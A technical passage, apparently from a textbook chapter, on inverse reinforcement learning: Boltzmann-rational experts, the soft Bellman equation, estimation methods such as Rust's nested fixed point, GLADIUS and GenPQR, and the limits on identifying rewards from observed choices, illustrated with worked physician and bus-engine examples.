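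Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, give a detailed design for such a test. They applied it to Jev, a commercial AI model that assigns probabilities to the labels in a list, for example to sort customers' questions to a bank. They first offered the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third label that was unrelated, similar to one of the two, or a paraphrase of the rival. They varied the order of the labels and repeated every set so they could subtract random variation from the measured shifts.

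Every kind of addition changed the odds. Adding a paraphrase of the rival label lowered the correct label's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the Luce model predicts a drop to about 0.49. The paraphrase received about a third, not half, of the probability that the two rival labels shared, so it was a partial substitute for the rival in Jev's choices.

Rajput and colleagues also tried asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This made the ratios between the scores almost independent of the other labels, as IIA requires, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than when the labels were compared directly.

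## Experts who act over a sequence of steps

So far, we have assumed that an expert's choice does not affect later ones. But a physician who orders a test today can choose a treatment with better information next week, and a driver who takes the motorway cannot turn off before the next exit. Such experts may accept a lower reward now to reach a better position later, so we can no longer infer an action's reward directly from how often they pick it.

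### States, transitions and long-run value

When the expert's actions can change the context, we call the context a *state* and still write it as x. After action a in state x, the next state is x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). These *transition probabilities* depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in ten steps counts as much as a reward of about 0.35 now.

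The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)

A *Boltzmann-rational* expert applies the softmax to these values instead of the rewards:

π(a | x) = exp(β Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(x, b))

This formula requires V(x′), which depends on how the expert will choose after reaching x′. Economists and computer scientists derived the same expression for V(x′) from different assumptions.

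### The soft Bellman equation from Gumbel noise

Rust's 1987 model describes a bus company's manager who decides when to replace engines. Economists call such models *dynamic discrete choice* models. At each step, the expert sees fresh, independent Gumbel noise ε(a) for every action and takes the action with the highest Q(x, a) + ε(a). The choice probabilities are therefore a softmax of the Q-values, by the same argument as for single choices.

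In the next state the expert will again see the noise before choosing. The value of reaching that state is therefore the average of the highest noisy value there. If β = 1 and we shift the noise to have mean zero, this average is

V(x) = ln Σ_b exp(Q(x, b))

Substituting it into the definition of Q gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) ln Σ_b exp(Q(x′, b))

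The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an expert without noise, uses the maximum of Q(x′, b) over actions b instead of the logarithm. The logarithm is never lower than this maximum, and with K actions it is at most ln K higher.

The derivation requires the noise to be drawn independently at each step. This fails if, for example, a physician notices that a patient is frail but doesn't record it, because the same observation then affects several visits. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and say economists make it mainly to keep the computation manageable.

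### The same equation from an entropy bonus

In *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, the rewards have no noise. The expert chooses probabilities π(a | x) to maximise the expected discounted sum of

r(x, a) + H(π(· | x))

where H is the entropy. If the expert will act optimally from the next step on, V(x′) is fixed, so Q(x, a) is fixed too. In state x the expert then faces the one-step problem from the section on Luce's axiom, with Q in place of r. The solution is the softmax, and the highest total is ln Σ_b exp(Q(x, b)). This is the same V as before, so Q satisfies the same soft Bellman equation.

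Kang's lecture note states the equivalence as a theorem. Both models have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, which is below 1. If the noise is independent Gumbel with unit scale and mean zero, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the models have the same Q and the same choice probabilities. They therefore produce the same distribution of *trajectories*, or sequences of states and actions, from the same starting state. For another inverse temperature, we rescale the noise and the entropy bonus as in the one-step case.

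If the noise has mean m instead of zero, every Q value rises by the same amount, γm/(1 − γ), so the choice probabilities don't change. For the standard Gumbel distribution and γ = 0.9, the shift is about 5.2.

The proof also requires the soft Bellman equation to have only one solution. If we insert two different guesses for Q into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeating the calculation from any starting guess therefore converges to the same Q, which is the only solution. With γ = 0.9, the error shrinks at least a hundredfold in 44 rounds.

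We therefore cannot tell the two models apart from records of states and actions. As in the one-step case, it is not obvious why an expert would value entropy. Entropy has a more natural meaning in the noise model, where it is the average noise term of the action the expert picks. When the expert picks action a, its noise term averages −ln π(a | x), because an unlikely action usually needs a large noise term to be picked. For probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, these averages are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Their mean, weighted by how often the expert picks each action, is 0.83, which is the entropy.

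### A two-step example

Suppose a physician can either treat a patient now, which gives a reward of 1 and closes the case, or order a test, which gives a reward of 0 but lets the physician choose among treatments A, B and C at the next visit. These treatments have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, respectively. The discount factor is 0.9 and β = 1.

We work backwards. The value of the second visit is ln(e² + e + 1) = 2.41, so

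Q(treat) = 1

Q(test) = 0 + 0.9 × 2.41 = 2.17

The physician orders the test with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.17)) = 0.76, although treating at once has the higher immediate reward. An analyst who fitted the one-step Luce model to these choices would conclude that the reward for the test is 1.17 higher than the reward for treating at once, when it is actually 1 lower.

The conclusion also depends on the discount factor. If the analyst knew the other rewards but assumed γ = 0.5, the same picks would imply a reward of 0.96 for the test instead of 0.

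Some models combine the softmax with the ordinary Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust give the example of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. In that model, the expert makes random errors now but evaluates the future as if they would make none. Under this assumption, the second visit is worth 2, the reward of the best treatment, and the probability of ordering the test falls to 0.69.

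### A softmax over actions or over whole trajectories

We could instead apply the softmax once, to complete trajectories, giving each a probability proportional to exp(total reward). The physician has four possible trajectories, and we don't discount their rewards.

| Trajectory | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Treat at once | 1 | 0.20 |
| Test, then A | 2 | 0.53 |
| Test, then B | 1 | 0.20 |
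| Test, then C | 0 | 0.07 |

The soft Bellman equation gives the same probabilities as the softmax over trajectories. With γ = 1, it gives the test a probability of 0.80 and A a probability of 0.665 after the test, so the probability of the test followed by A is 0.53. The two methods agree whenever actions have deterministic results and there is no discounting. With γ = 0.9, the softmax over trajectories gives the test a probability of 0.78, while the soft Bellman equation gives it 0.76.

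The difference can be much larger when the results of actions are uncertain. Suppose a safe treatment always gives a reward of 2, while a risky one gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 2, so the soft Bellman equation makes them equally likely. If we instead weight each trajectory by exp(total reward) times the probability of its transitions, the risky treatment gets a weight of (e⁴ + 1)/2 = 27.8 and the safe one e² = 7.4. The model then predicts that the physician picks the risky treatment 79% of the time. It also predicts that the risky treatment succeeds 98% of the time, as if the physician could choose the outcome.

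Ziebart's first method, from 2008, had this bias towards risk because it counted the randomness of the transitions as part of the entropy. The 2010 version counts only the randomness of the expert's choices, which he called *causal entropy*, and leads to the soft Bellman equation. The bias does no harm on a road network, where turning left reliably leads to the road on the left. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's group correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips.

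The soft Bellman equation can still predict poorly when some routes are near-copies of each other. Suppose a driver can take a direct road or enter a junction from which two roads lead to the destination, and all three routes have the same total reward. The soft Bellman equation gives each route a probability of 1/3. The softmax with the ordinary Bellman equation gives the direct road 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Rawat and Rust count this unequal split as a defect, since equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two roads beyond the junction are almost the same, like the red and blue buses, the sensible prediction is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

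### Fitting the reward by solving the problem repeatedly

The likelihood is still a product of choice probabilities, now over all the steps of all the trajectories. The transition probabilities multiply it by a factor that does not depend on the reward, so we can leave that factor out when fitting θ. But each choice probability depends on Q, which depends on the rewards of every state the expert might reach later.

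Rust's *nested fixed point* method uses two loops. For each trial value of θ, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the likelihood. The outer loop changes θ to increase the likelihood. The inner loop takes much more computation as the number of states grows. Six variables with ten values each give a million states, and one step of the fast solver that Rust used can then take around 10¹⁸ operations unless the problem has special structure.

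Ziebart's algorithm also solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights. It then calculates the expected total of each feature under the resulting policy and adjusts the weights by the difference from the expert's totals. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that Rust's and Ziebart's methods are equivalent for linear rewards, because the gradient of Rust's expected log-likelihood is this difference in features. This result extends the rule for single choices, where the fitted model reproduces the feature totals of the expert's picks.

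### Using the expert's observed choices as a shortcut

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the soft Bellman equation for every trial value of θ. The records show how often experts choose each action in later states, so we can use these frequencies to calculate the value of reaching those states.

Suppose that after the test, physicians choose A, B and C in 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of cases. The entropy of these choices is 0.83, so

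Q(test) = r(test) + 0.9 × [0.665 r(A) + 0.245 r(B) + 0.090 r(C) + 0.83]

The unknown rewards now enter only through a weighted sum. If the reward is linear in some features, we can calculate the expected future total of each feature once, add the known entropy term, and fit an ordinary Luce model. For a problem with many steps, this requires solving one system of linear equations per feature and one more for the entropy.

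The disadvantage is that errors in the frequencies carry over to the reward. If only five physicians in the data reached a certain state, their choices give a poor estimate of the choice probabilities there. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed repeating the procedure. After fitting the reward, their method computes new choice probabilities from it, uses them in place of the observed frequencies, and fits again. If the process converges, it gives the same estimate as Rust's method. Sanghvi and colleagues report that it usually needs fewer than ten rounds, but the first estimate must be close enough to the optimal policy.

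### Learning from recorded transitions

These methods need transition probabilities, which are hard to write down in some applications. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The text of the episode is part of the state, and nobody has a formula for the probability of the next episode's text. Lee, Sudhir and Wang therefore used a neural network to learn the readers' rewards directly from recorded sequences. Their fitted model accurately predicted how readers' behaviour would change in a field experiment.

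Each recorded transition shows only one of the next states that could have followed, and methods that use these records must account for this. Suppose an action leads to states worth 4 or 0 with equal probability. Its long-run value should use the average, 2. Comparing this correct value with the value of the single recorded next state gives a squared error of (4 − 2)² or (0 − 2)², which is 4 in both cases, before discounting. Minimising such errors therefore favours value functions that give the possible next states similar values, and more data does not remove this bias.

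Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, correct for it with a method called GLADIUS. One neural network estimates Q, and a second estimates the average value of the next state, which we can call W(x, a). The first network's loss has two parts:

- the negative log-likelihood of the expert's picks under the softmax of Q
- the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, minus γ² times the second network's squared error

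In the example, the second network learns the average, 2, and also has a squared error of 4, so the subtraction removes the bias. The second part of the loss uses only actions whose reward the analyst knows in advance, an assumption the next section examines. Training alternates between the two networks, and the fitted reward is Q(x, a) − γW(x, a).

Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training reaches the best possible fit. The error in Q then shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. Sufficiently wide neural networks satisfy the main condition with high probability. This result may not cover the networks in the bus experiments, which had only two hidden layers of ten units.

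### How GLADIUS performed

The experiments used a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, a new engine costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Each bus contributes 100 decisions. The table shows the average percentage error in the fitted rewards.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's nested fixed point | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
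| ML-IRL, another likelihood method | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ, which groups similar states | 4.92 | 1.55 | out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS surprisingly matched or beat the first two methods, even though they received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data. Managers usually replaced engines early, so most of the records and most of the weight in the error measure came from low mileages, where GLADIUS was slightly more accurate. At a mileage of 10, which did not occur in the tabulated data, the true reward was −10, and Rust's method estimated −10.1 while GLADIUS estimated −9.4. Knowing the correct form of the reward is therefore more useful for predicting rewards in states that experts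 rarely visit.

IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning did badly because neither enforces the soft Bellman equation. IQ-Learn matches how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action there, and behavioural cloning only predicts the expert's choices.

Kang and colleagues then added variables that had no effect on the rewards or mileage, without labeling them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two added variables to 2.5% with five and 11.4% with a hundred. A hundred variables create about 10¹³⁰ possible states, far too many for Rust's method. The test shows that GLADIUS can ignore much irrelevant information, but the reward was as simple as before.

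They expected cloning to be better at reproducing behaviour under unchanged conditions, since it has an easier task. The results on a simulated lunar landing were mixed. With one expert demonstration, GLADIUS earned 107% of the expert's average reward and cloning earned 103%. With seven, GLADIUS earned 101% and cloning 106%. Scores varied by 10 percentage points or more between landings.

### Reducing the problem to classification and regression

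*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), by van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, separates the two tasks that GLADIUS combines. Their method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. The logarithm of the predicted probability, u(x, a) = ln π(a | x), is itself a reward function that explains the expert's choices perfectly, but it is usually the wrong one because it mixes immediate rewards with the value of later states.

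To separate them, the analyst must supply some information about the reward in every state. GenPQR requires the average reward g(x) under a chosen reference policy μ. Knowing the reward of one action per state is a special case, in which μ always takes that action. The method then solves

Q̃(x, a) = u(x, a) − g(x) + γ × (average of Q̃ in the next state under μ)

This equation is linear, and ordinary regression can solve it. We start with Q̃ = 0, calculate the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fit a regression to the results, and repeat with the new Q̃. The reward is then

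r(x, a) = Q̃(x, a) − (average of Q̃ in state x under μ) + g(x)

Suppose we know that treating at once has a reward of 1 and that C has a reward of 0, and we want to find the test's reward. The observed probabilities are 0.237 for treating at once, 0.763 for the test, and 0.090 for C at the second visit. Their logarithms are −1.438, −0.271 and −2.408. Since the reference policy takes C at the second visit,

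Q̃(treat) = −1.438 − 1 = −2.438

Q̃(test) = −0.271 − 1 + 0.9 × (−2.408) = −3.438

The test's reward is −3.438 + 2.438 + 1 = 0, as it should be.

The logarithm makes the method sensitive to rare actions. If an expert picks an action 1% of the time and the classifier estimates 2%, the logarithm is off by 0.69, but the same one-point error at 50% changes it by only 0.02. Van der Laan and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the rarest action becomes less likely. The effect of classification errors can also grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), because each error affects the value of every state that leads to the one where it occurs. An expert who plans far ahead and almost never deviates from the best action is therefore especially hard to learn from.

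The experiments compared GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, on simulated experts with five actions, one of which had a known reward of zero. DeepPQR learns long-run values only from the steps where the expert took the zero-reward action, while GenPQR uses all the steps. Both methods used the same estimate of the expert's policy. The table shows the mean squared error of the fitted rewards, averaged over 100 runs.

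| Trajectories | Share of steps with the known action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR was largest when the known action was rare. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

GenPQR's error also depended on the classifier and the regression method. In a comparison with 1,000 trajectories, the error was 0.37 with a plain neural network classifier and 0.63 with a more elaborate adversarial method, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. When boosted decision trees replaced the neural network in the regression step, the error was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79.

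The simulated experts followed the soft Bellman equation exactly, as in the bus experiments, so these results do not show how well the methods work when experts plan differently.

In the last experiment, the known average reward came from a second data set that recorded states and outcomes but not actions. A hospital might have such data if it tracked how patients fared but not which treatment they received. With 20 actions, GenPQR had an error of 0.44 when it used the action with known reward. When it used the outcome data instead, the error was 0.45 with 100 extra trajectories and 0.21 with 5,000. The error fell to 0.10 when the researchers supplied the true choice probabilities and average rewards, so estimating them accounted for more than half of the 0.21.

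## What choices cannot reveal about the reward

GenPQR needs outside information about the reward in every state because different reward functions can lead to the same choices. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. To see which parts of the reward are identifiable, suppose the analyst has unlimited data and so knows every choice probability exactly.

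### The zero point and the scale

Adding the same number to every reward in a context leaves the Luce probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the picks as well as 102, 101 and 100. The constant doesn't affect which answer to a question is best, but if an engineer scores answers to many questions and keeps those with a fitted reward above 1.5, the selection depends on each question's constant. Annotators who only compare answers to the same question provide no evidence about these constants.

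Choices also don't determine the scale of the reward, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. Suppose one physician picks A 67% of the time and another picks it 87% of the time. If A and the two alternatives have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for both physicians, their inverse temperatures are 1 and 2. But both could have an inverse temperature of 1 if the second physician's rewards are 4, 2 and 0. The second physician may be more reliable or may think the differences between the options matter more. We cannot say how rational an expert is until we fix the unit of reward.

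The unit matters when we combine the reward with something else. Suppose A is expensive, so the hospital subtracts 1.5 from A's reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.5, 1 and 0, and B is best. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.5, 2 and 0, and A is best. Asking the expert to choose between gambles would not determine the unit either because, as Pitis notes, the standard axioms of expected utility leave the zero point and the unit free.

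### The rankings behind the choice probabilities

Without the assumption of Gumbel noise, even choices from every subset may not determine the distribution over rankings. We saw this with the two populations that rank four options differently but choose alike. Four options have 24 rankings and so 23 free probabilities, but the six pairs, four triples and the full set provide only 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent choice probabilities. For five options the numbers are 119 and 49. The choice probabilities are enough to predict picks from these sets, but not to determine which preferences go together.

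Even the complete distribution over rankings would not determine the average rewards. Suppose A is better than B on 60% of occasions, by 1 each time, and B is better on the other 40%, by 3. The expert picks A more often, but B's average reward is 0.6 higher. The Luce model rules out this case by assuming that every option has noise of the same shape and size. Pairwise choices cannot fully test that assumption. Yellott showed that they do not determine the noise distribution, and a high mean can be indistinguishable from a wide spread in such choices.

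### Experts who plan ahead

For experts who act over several steps, we can also move reward from one step to another. Let Φ(x) be any number for each state x, with Φ = 0 once a case is closed. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward with

r̃(x, a) = r(x, a) + Φ(x) − γ Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) Φ(x′)

Every action in state x gains Φ(x), and every action that leads to x loses the discounted equivalent in advance.

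Kang gives a short proof that the expert's choices stay the same. He substitutes Q̃(x, a) = Q(x, a) + Φ(x) into the soft Bellman equation as the new long-run value. Adding Φ(x′) to all the values in state x′ raises ln Σ exp(Q(x′, b)) by Φ(x′). The discounted average of this increase cancels the last term of r̃, so the right-hand side equals Q(x, a) + Φ(x), as required. Since Φ(x) is the same for every action, the softmax does not change. With γ = 0, shaping only adds a constant to the rewards in each context.

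In the earlier example of the physician who can treat at once or order a test, setting Φ = 5 for the second visit raises the rewards of the treatments there from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5, and lowers the reward of the test from 0 to −4.5. The long-run value of the test is still −4.5 + 0.9 × 7.41 = 2.17. We therefore cannot tell from physicians' choices whether the test is harmless, or unpleasant but followed by a visit that is valuable whatever the treatment.

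The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is the only ambiguity if the reward depends only on the state and action, and the noise distribution, transition probabilities and discount factor are known. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a second ambiguity. Suppose a test is equally likely to come back positive or negative. A reward of 0 for either result has the same average as a reward of 1 for a positive result and −1 for a negative one, so both lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. They prove that shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities, whether experts follow the soft Bellman equation or apply the softmax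 to ordinary optimal values.

### When the ambiguity does harm

For a given starting state, shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, and redistribution does not change it. All rewards that fit a softmax expert therefore rank all policies the same way in the original environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the ambiguity causes no problems there. The choices of an expert who never makes mistakes reveal less, because they identify the best policies but generally not the order of the others.

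A reward learned in one setting can lead to wrong choices in another. Suppose a fifth of the patients at a new clinic never return after the test. With the original rewards, the test followed by A is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, more than the 1 for treating at once. With the shaped rewards, it is worth only −4.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 7 = 0.54, so treating at once looks better, even though both rewards fit the old clinic's records perfectly. The recommendations also differ if every patient returns but the discount factor is 0.7 instead of 0.9.

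Redistribution can change the average reward after even a tiny change in the transition probabilities. If positive and negative results are equally likely, rewards of u and −u average to 0 for any u. At a hospital where 51% of results are positive, the average is 0.02u, which is 1 if u = 50 and −1 if u = −50. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ, for any average we choose, some reward that fits the old data gives that average in the new environment.

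This statement concerns what the data guarantee, and it holds only if rewards can be arbitrarily large. If we knew that u was between −1 and 1, the error here would be at most 0.02. The statement also requires rewards to depend on the next state, although the clinic example shows that shaping alone can mislead us even when they don't.

The table summarises the effects when the softmax model is correct.

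| Left open by choices | Finding the best policy in the same environment | Reuse in a new environment | Adding another reward in the same environment | Comparing contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in each context (single choices) | Harmless | Harmful if actions now affect later contexts | Harmless | Harmful |
| Scale | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful if β differs between contexts |
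| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| Redistribution | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless for average rewards |

### Ways to remove the ambiguity

Magnac and Thesmar's solution, which GenPQR generalises, is an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward the analyst already knows. Suppose this reward is 0 and call the action a₀. The softmax formula implies that V(x) = Q(x, a) − ln π(a | x) for every action, where V(x) is the value of the state. Applying this to the anchor gives

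V(x) = −ln π(a₀ | x) + γ Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a₀) V(x′)

No unknown reward appears in this equation, and it has only one solution because γ is below 1. Once we have V, the reward of any other action is

r(x, a) = V(x) + ln π(a | x) − γ Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which choices the model can represent. However, the anchor's value must be correct if the recovered rewards are to be used in a new environment. If C's true reward is 5 and the analyst sets it to 0, the analyst recovers the original rewards when the shaped rewards are the true ones. The recovered rewards fit the old clinic perfectly but give the new clinic the wrong advice. In Rust's bus problem, the anchor is the action of replacing the engine, and the analyst can get its cost from the company's accounts.

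*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to learn the reward and the shaping separately. Like the adversarial method tested with GenPQR, it trains a policy to fool a classifier, but here the classifier's score combines a reward for the current state with a shaping term. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state helps because shaping usually makes it depend on the action too. If two actions in one state lead with certainty to different next states, the shaped reward is the same for both actions only if Φ is the same in both next states. When enough of these equalities connect the states, Φ must be constant. Kang lists the conditions for removing the ambiguity, all of which must hold: the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the transitions connect the states well enough and the data cover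 them, and training reaches its exact optimum.

Observing the same expert in several environments can also narrow down the reward. Suppose we observe physicians at both clinics and they have the same rewards. A nonzero Φ for the second visit would have to change the test's reward by −0.9Φ to fit the first clinic and by −0.72Φ to fit the second, so Φ must be 0. Two known discount rates would have the same effect. In this example, the choices still don't determine a constant added to both actions at the first visit. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in this way. This approach works only if the rewards are the same at both clinics and the physicians at the second clinic know how many patients fail to return.

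Skalse and colleagues also show that if β is known and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparing a single step with doing nothing reveals that step's reward. Comparisons of complete trajectories from the start still cannot rule out all reward shaping. The single-step result requires people to judge the step only by the reward earned within it, but someone watching a driver join a motorway may instead judge where the road leads.

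To fix the scale, we need a choice for which we know the difference in reward. Without one, setting β = 1 only defines a unit. Suppose experts choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical treatments three times as often as the other when it saves £100. Then β is ln 3, or about 1.1, per £100, and we can express the other rewards in pounds. This assumes that the experts' choices are equally noisy in other cases, which may be false if they think harder when a patient's life is at stake.

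### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the analyst correctly models how the expert chooses. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the choice model still lead to a usable reward when data are unlimited and the reward model can represent any reward function.

If we only want the best policy in the same environment, the softmax over ordinary optimal values finds it for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The near-copies discussed earlier can violate this condition, because they split the picks that would otherwise go to the best answer.

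A wrong β only rescales the reward, so the fitted reward still ranks all policies correctly. This is the only error that the Luce and soft Bellman models can tolerate if the whole ranking must be right. Other errors can change the ranking. For example, suppose the rewards of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Luce model then fits rewards of about 2.74, 1.56 and 0. Under the fitted rewards, always choosing B is slightly better than choosing A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time (1.56 against 1.51), but the true averages are 1.00 and 1.10. Choosing B loses only 0.10 in average reward, so failing this strict test does not always mean a bad decision. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no errors by either standard.

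Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be much worse. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 but the analyst assumes 0.91. One reward that fits the two-step example gives the treatments 102, 101 and 100 and the test −91.02. With the true discount factor, the test followed by A is then worth only 0.78, so treating at once looks better under the fitted reward, although the test's true value is 1.8. The error of 0.01 has such a large effect because it multiplies an arbitrary constant of 100. If the analyst knows that C's reward is 0, the same error only changes the test's reward from 0 to −0.02. An anchor can therefore remove the ambiguity and also make the fit less sensitive to a wrong model.

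Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring differences due to scaling, shaping and redistribution. They prove that any error in the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the rewards about 0.5 apart, which means they are nearly unrelated. Small errors in the expert's observed choice probabilities can also reverse the reward, but the proof uses experts who are almost indifferent between all options. Both results describe worst cases. Skalse and Abate also report experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of the expert can cause large errors, but that making the model less wrong reduces them.

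Much research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically* rather than exponentially, for example by weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and later benefit from it (30). Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting might infer that this person enjoys paying for memberships. Skalse and Abate also show that even an analyst who knows the right discount function generally cannot learn enough from behaviour to find the policy that is optimal for such a person's reward.

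### Imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have the analyst declare an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the best possible, rather than model how people make mistakes. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which all demonstrators are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, and if the limits are correct, it never removes the true reward.

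In two constructed examples, likelihood methods choose a bad reward but the feasible-set approach does not. In the first, A is better than B. One good demonstrator picks A 95% of the time, and many bad ones always pick B. The maximum entropy method gives each demonstrator a fixed inverse temperature β based on their declared quality. With β = 10 for the good demonstrator and β = 1 for each bad one, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make B's fitted reward at least 0.5 higher than A's. Under a softmax with a positive β, even a poor demonstrator picks the better option at least half the time, so the 27 demonstrators' consistent mistake counts as evidence for B.

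If we declare that the good demonstrator loses at most 0.05, then B can be better than A by at most about 0.05 under any reward in the feasible set. The limit for the bad demonstrators is 1, the largest possible loss, so their choices have no influence. The choices rule out the wrong reward only when combined with these limits.

The second example uses rankings of demonstrators. The good demonstrator always picks A, two middling ones pick A 5% of the time and B otherwise, and the bad one always picks C. The true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. The data rank each of the other three demonstrators above the bad one, but do not compare the good one with the middling ones. Fitted rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Since two of the three comparisons mainly favour B, maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives B the entire reward.

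This failure depends heavily on the lack of a comparison between the good demonstrator and a middling one. If we add a single record in which the good demonstrator wins that comparison, the likelihood gives A a reward of about 0.94. The example is more a warning about which demonstrators to compare than evidence that ranking methods usually fail.

Kim and colleagues also ran experiments with demonstrators who had complementary knowledge, each knowing only one of the 20 shortcuts in a simulated grid. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible set but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

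In a second experiment, five demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools, and each knew how to use one tool. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained with the feasible-set method scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time when there was one demonstrator and 75% when there were five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, worse than guessing. The feasible-set method also received a baseline solution in which every tool was wrong, and this extra information may explain part of its advantage. The limits on the demonstrators' losses are often unknown in practice, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them on validation data.

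### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

We could try to learn how the expert makes mistakes from the same data as the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this cannot work without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. In the running example, an expert who picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 may have

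- rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and an inverse temperature of 1
- rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and an inverse temperature of −1, and so tend to pick the worst answer
- equal rewards for all three answers and a habit of picking them with these probabilities.

Data from several environments helped with shaping, but they cannot distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who always minimises its negative, because the two behave identically in every possible environment.

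Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Any reward and planner that together reproduce the behaviour contain a full description of it, so they cannot be much simpler than the shortest such description. But we can turn that shortest description into a reward and planner while adding almost no complexity, for example by setting the reward to zero everywhere and having the planner simply output the behaviour. This empty explanation is therefore always about as simple as the simplest one available. Simplicity thus gives us no reliable reason to choose the right explanation, although the argument does not prove that the right explanation is always more complex.

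One reply is to learn a planner from people's mistakes in tasks where we know the reward, such as chess, and use it in other tasks. This requires that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

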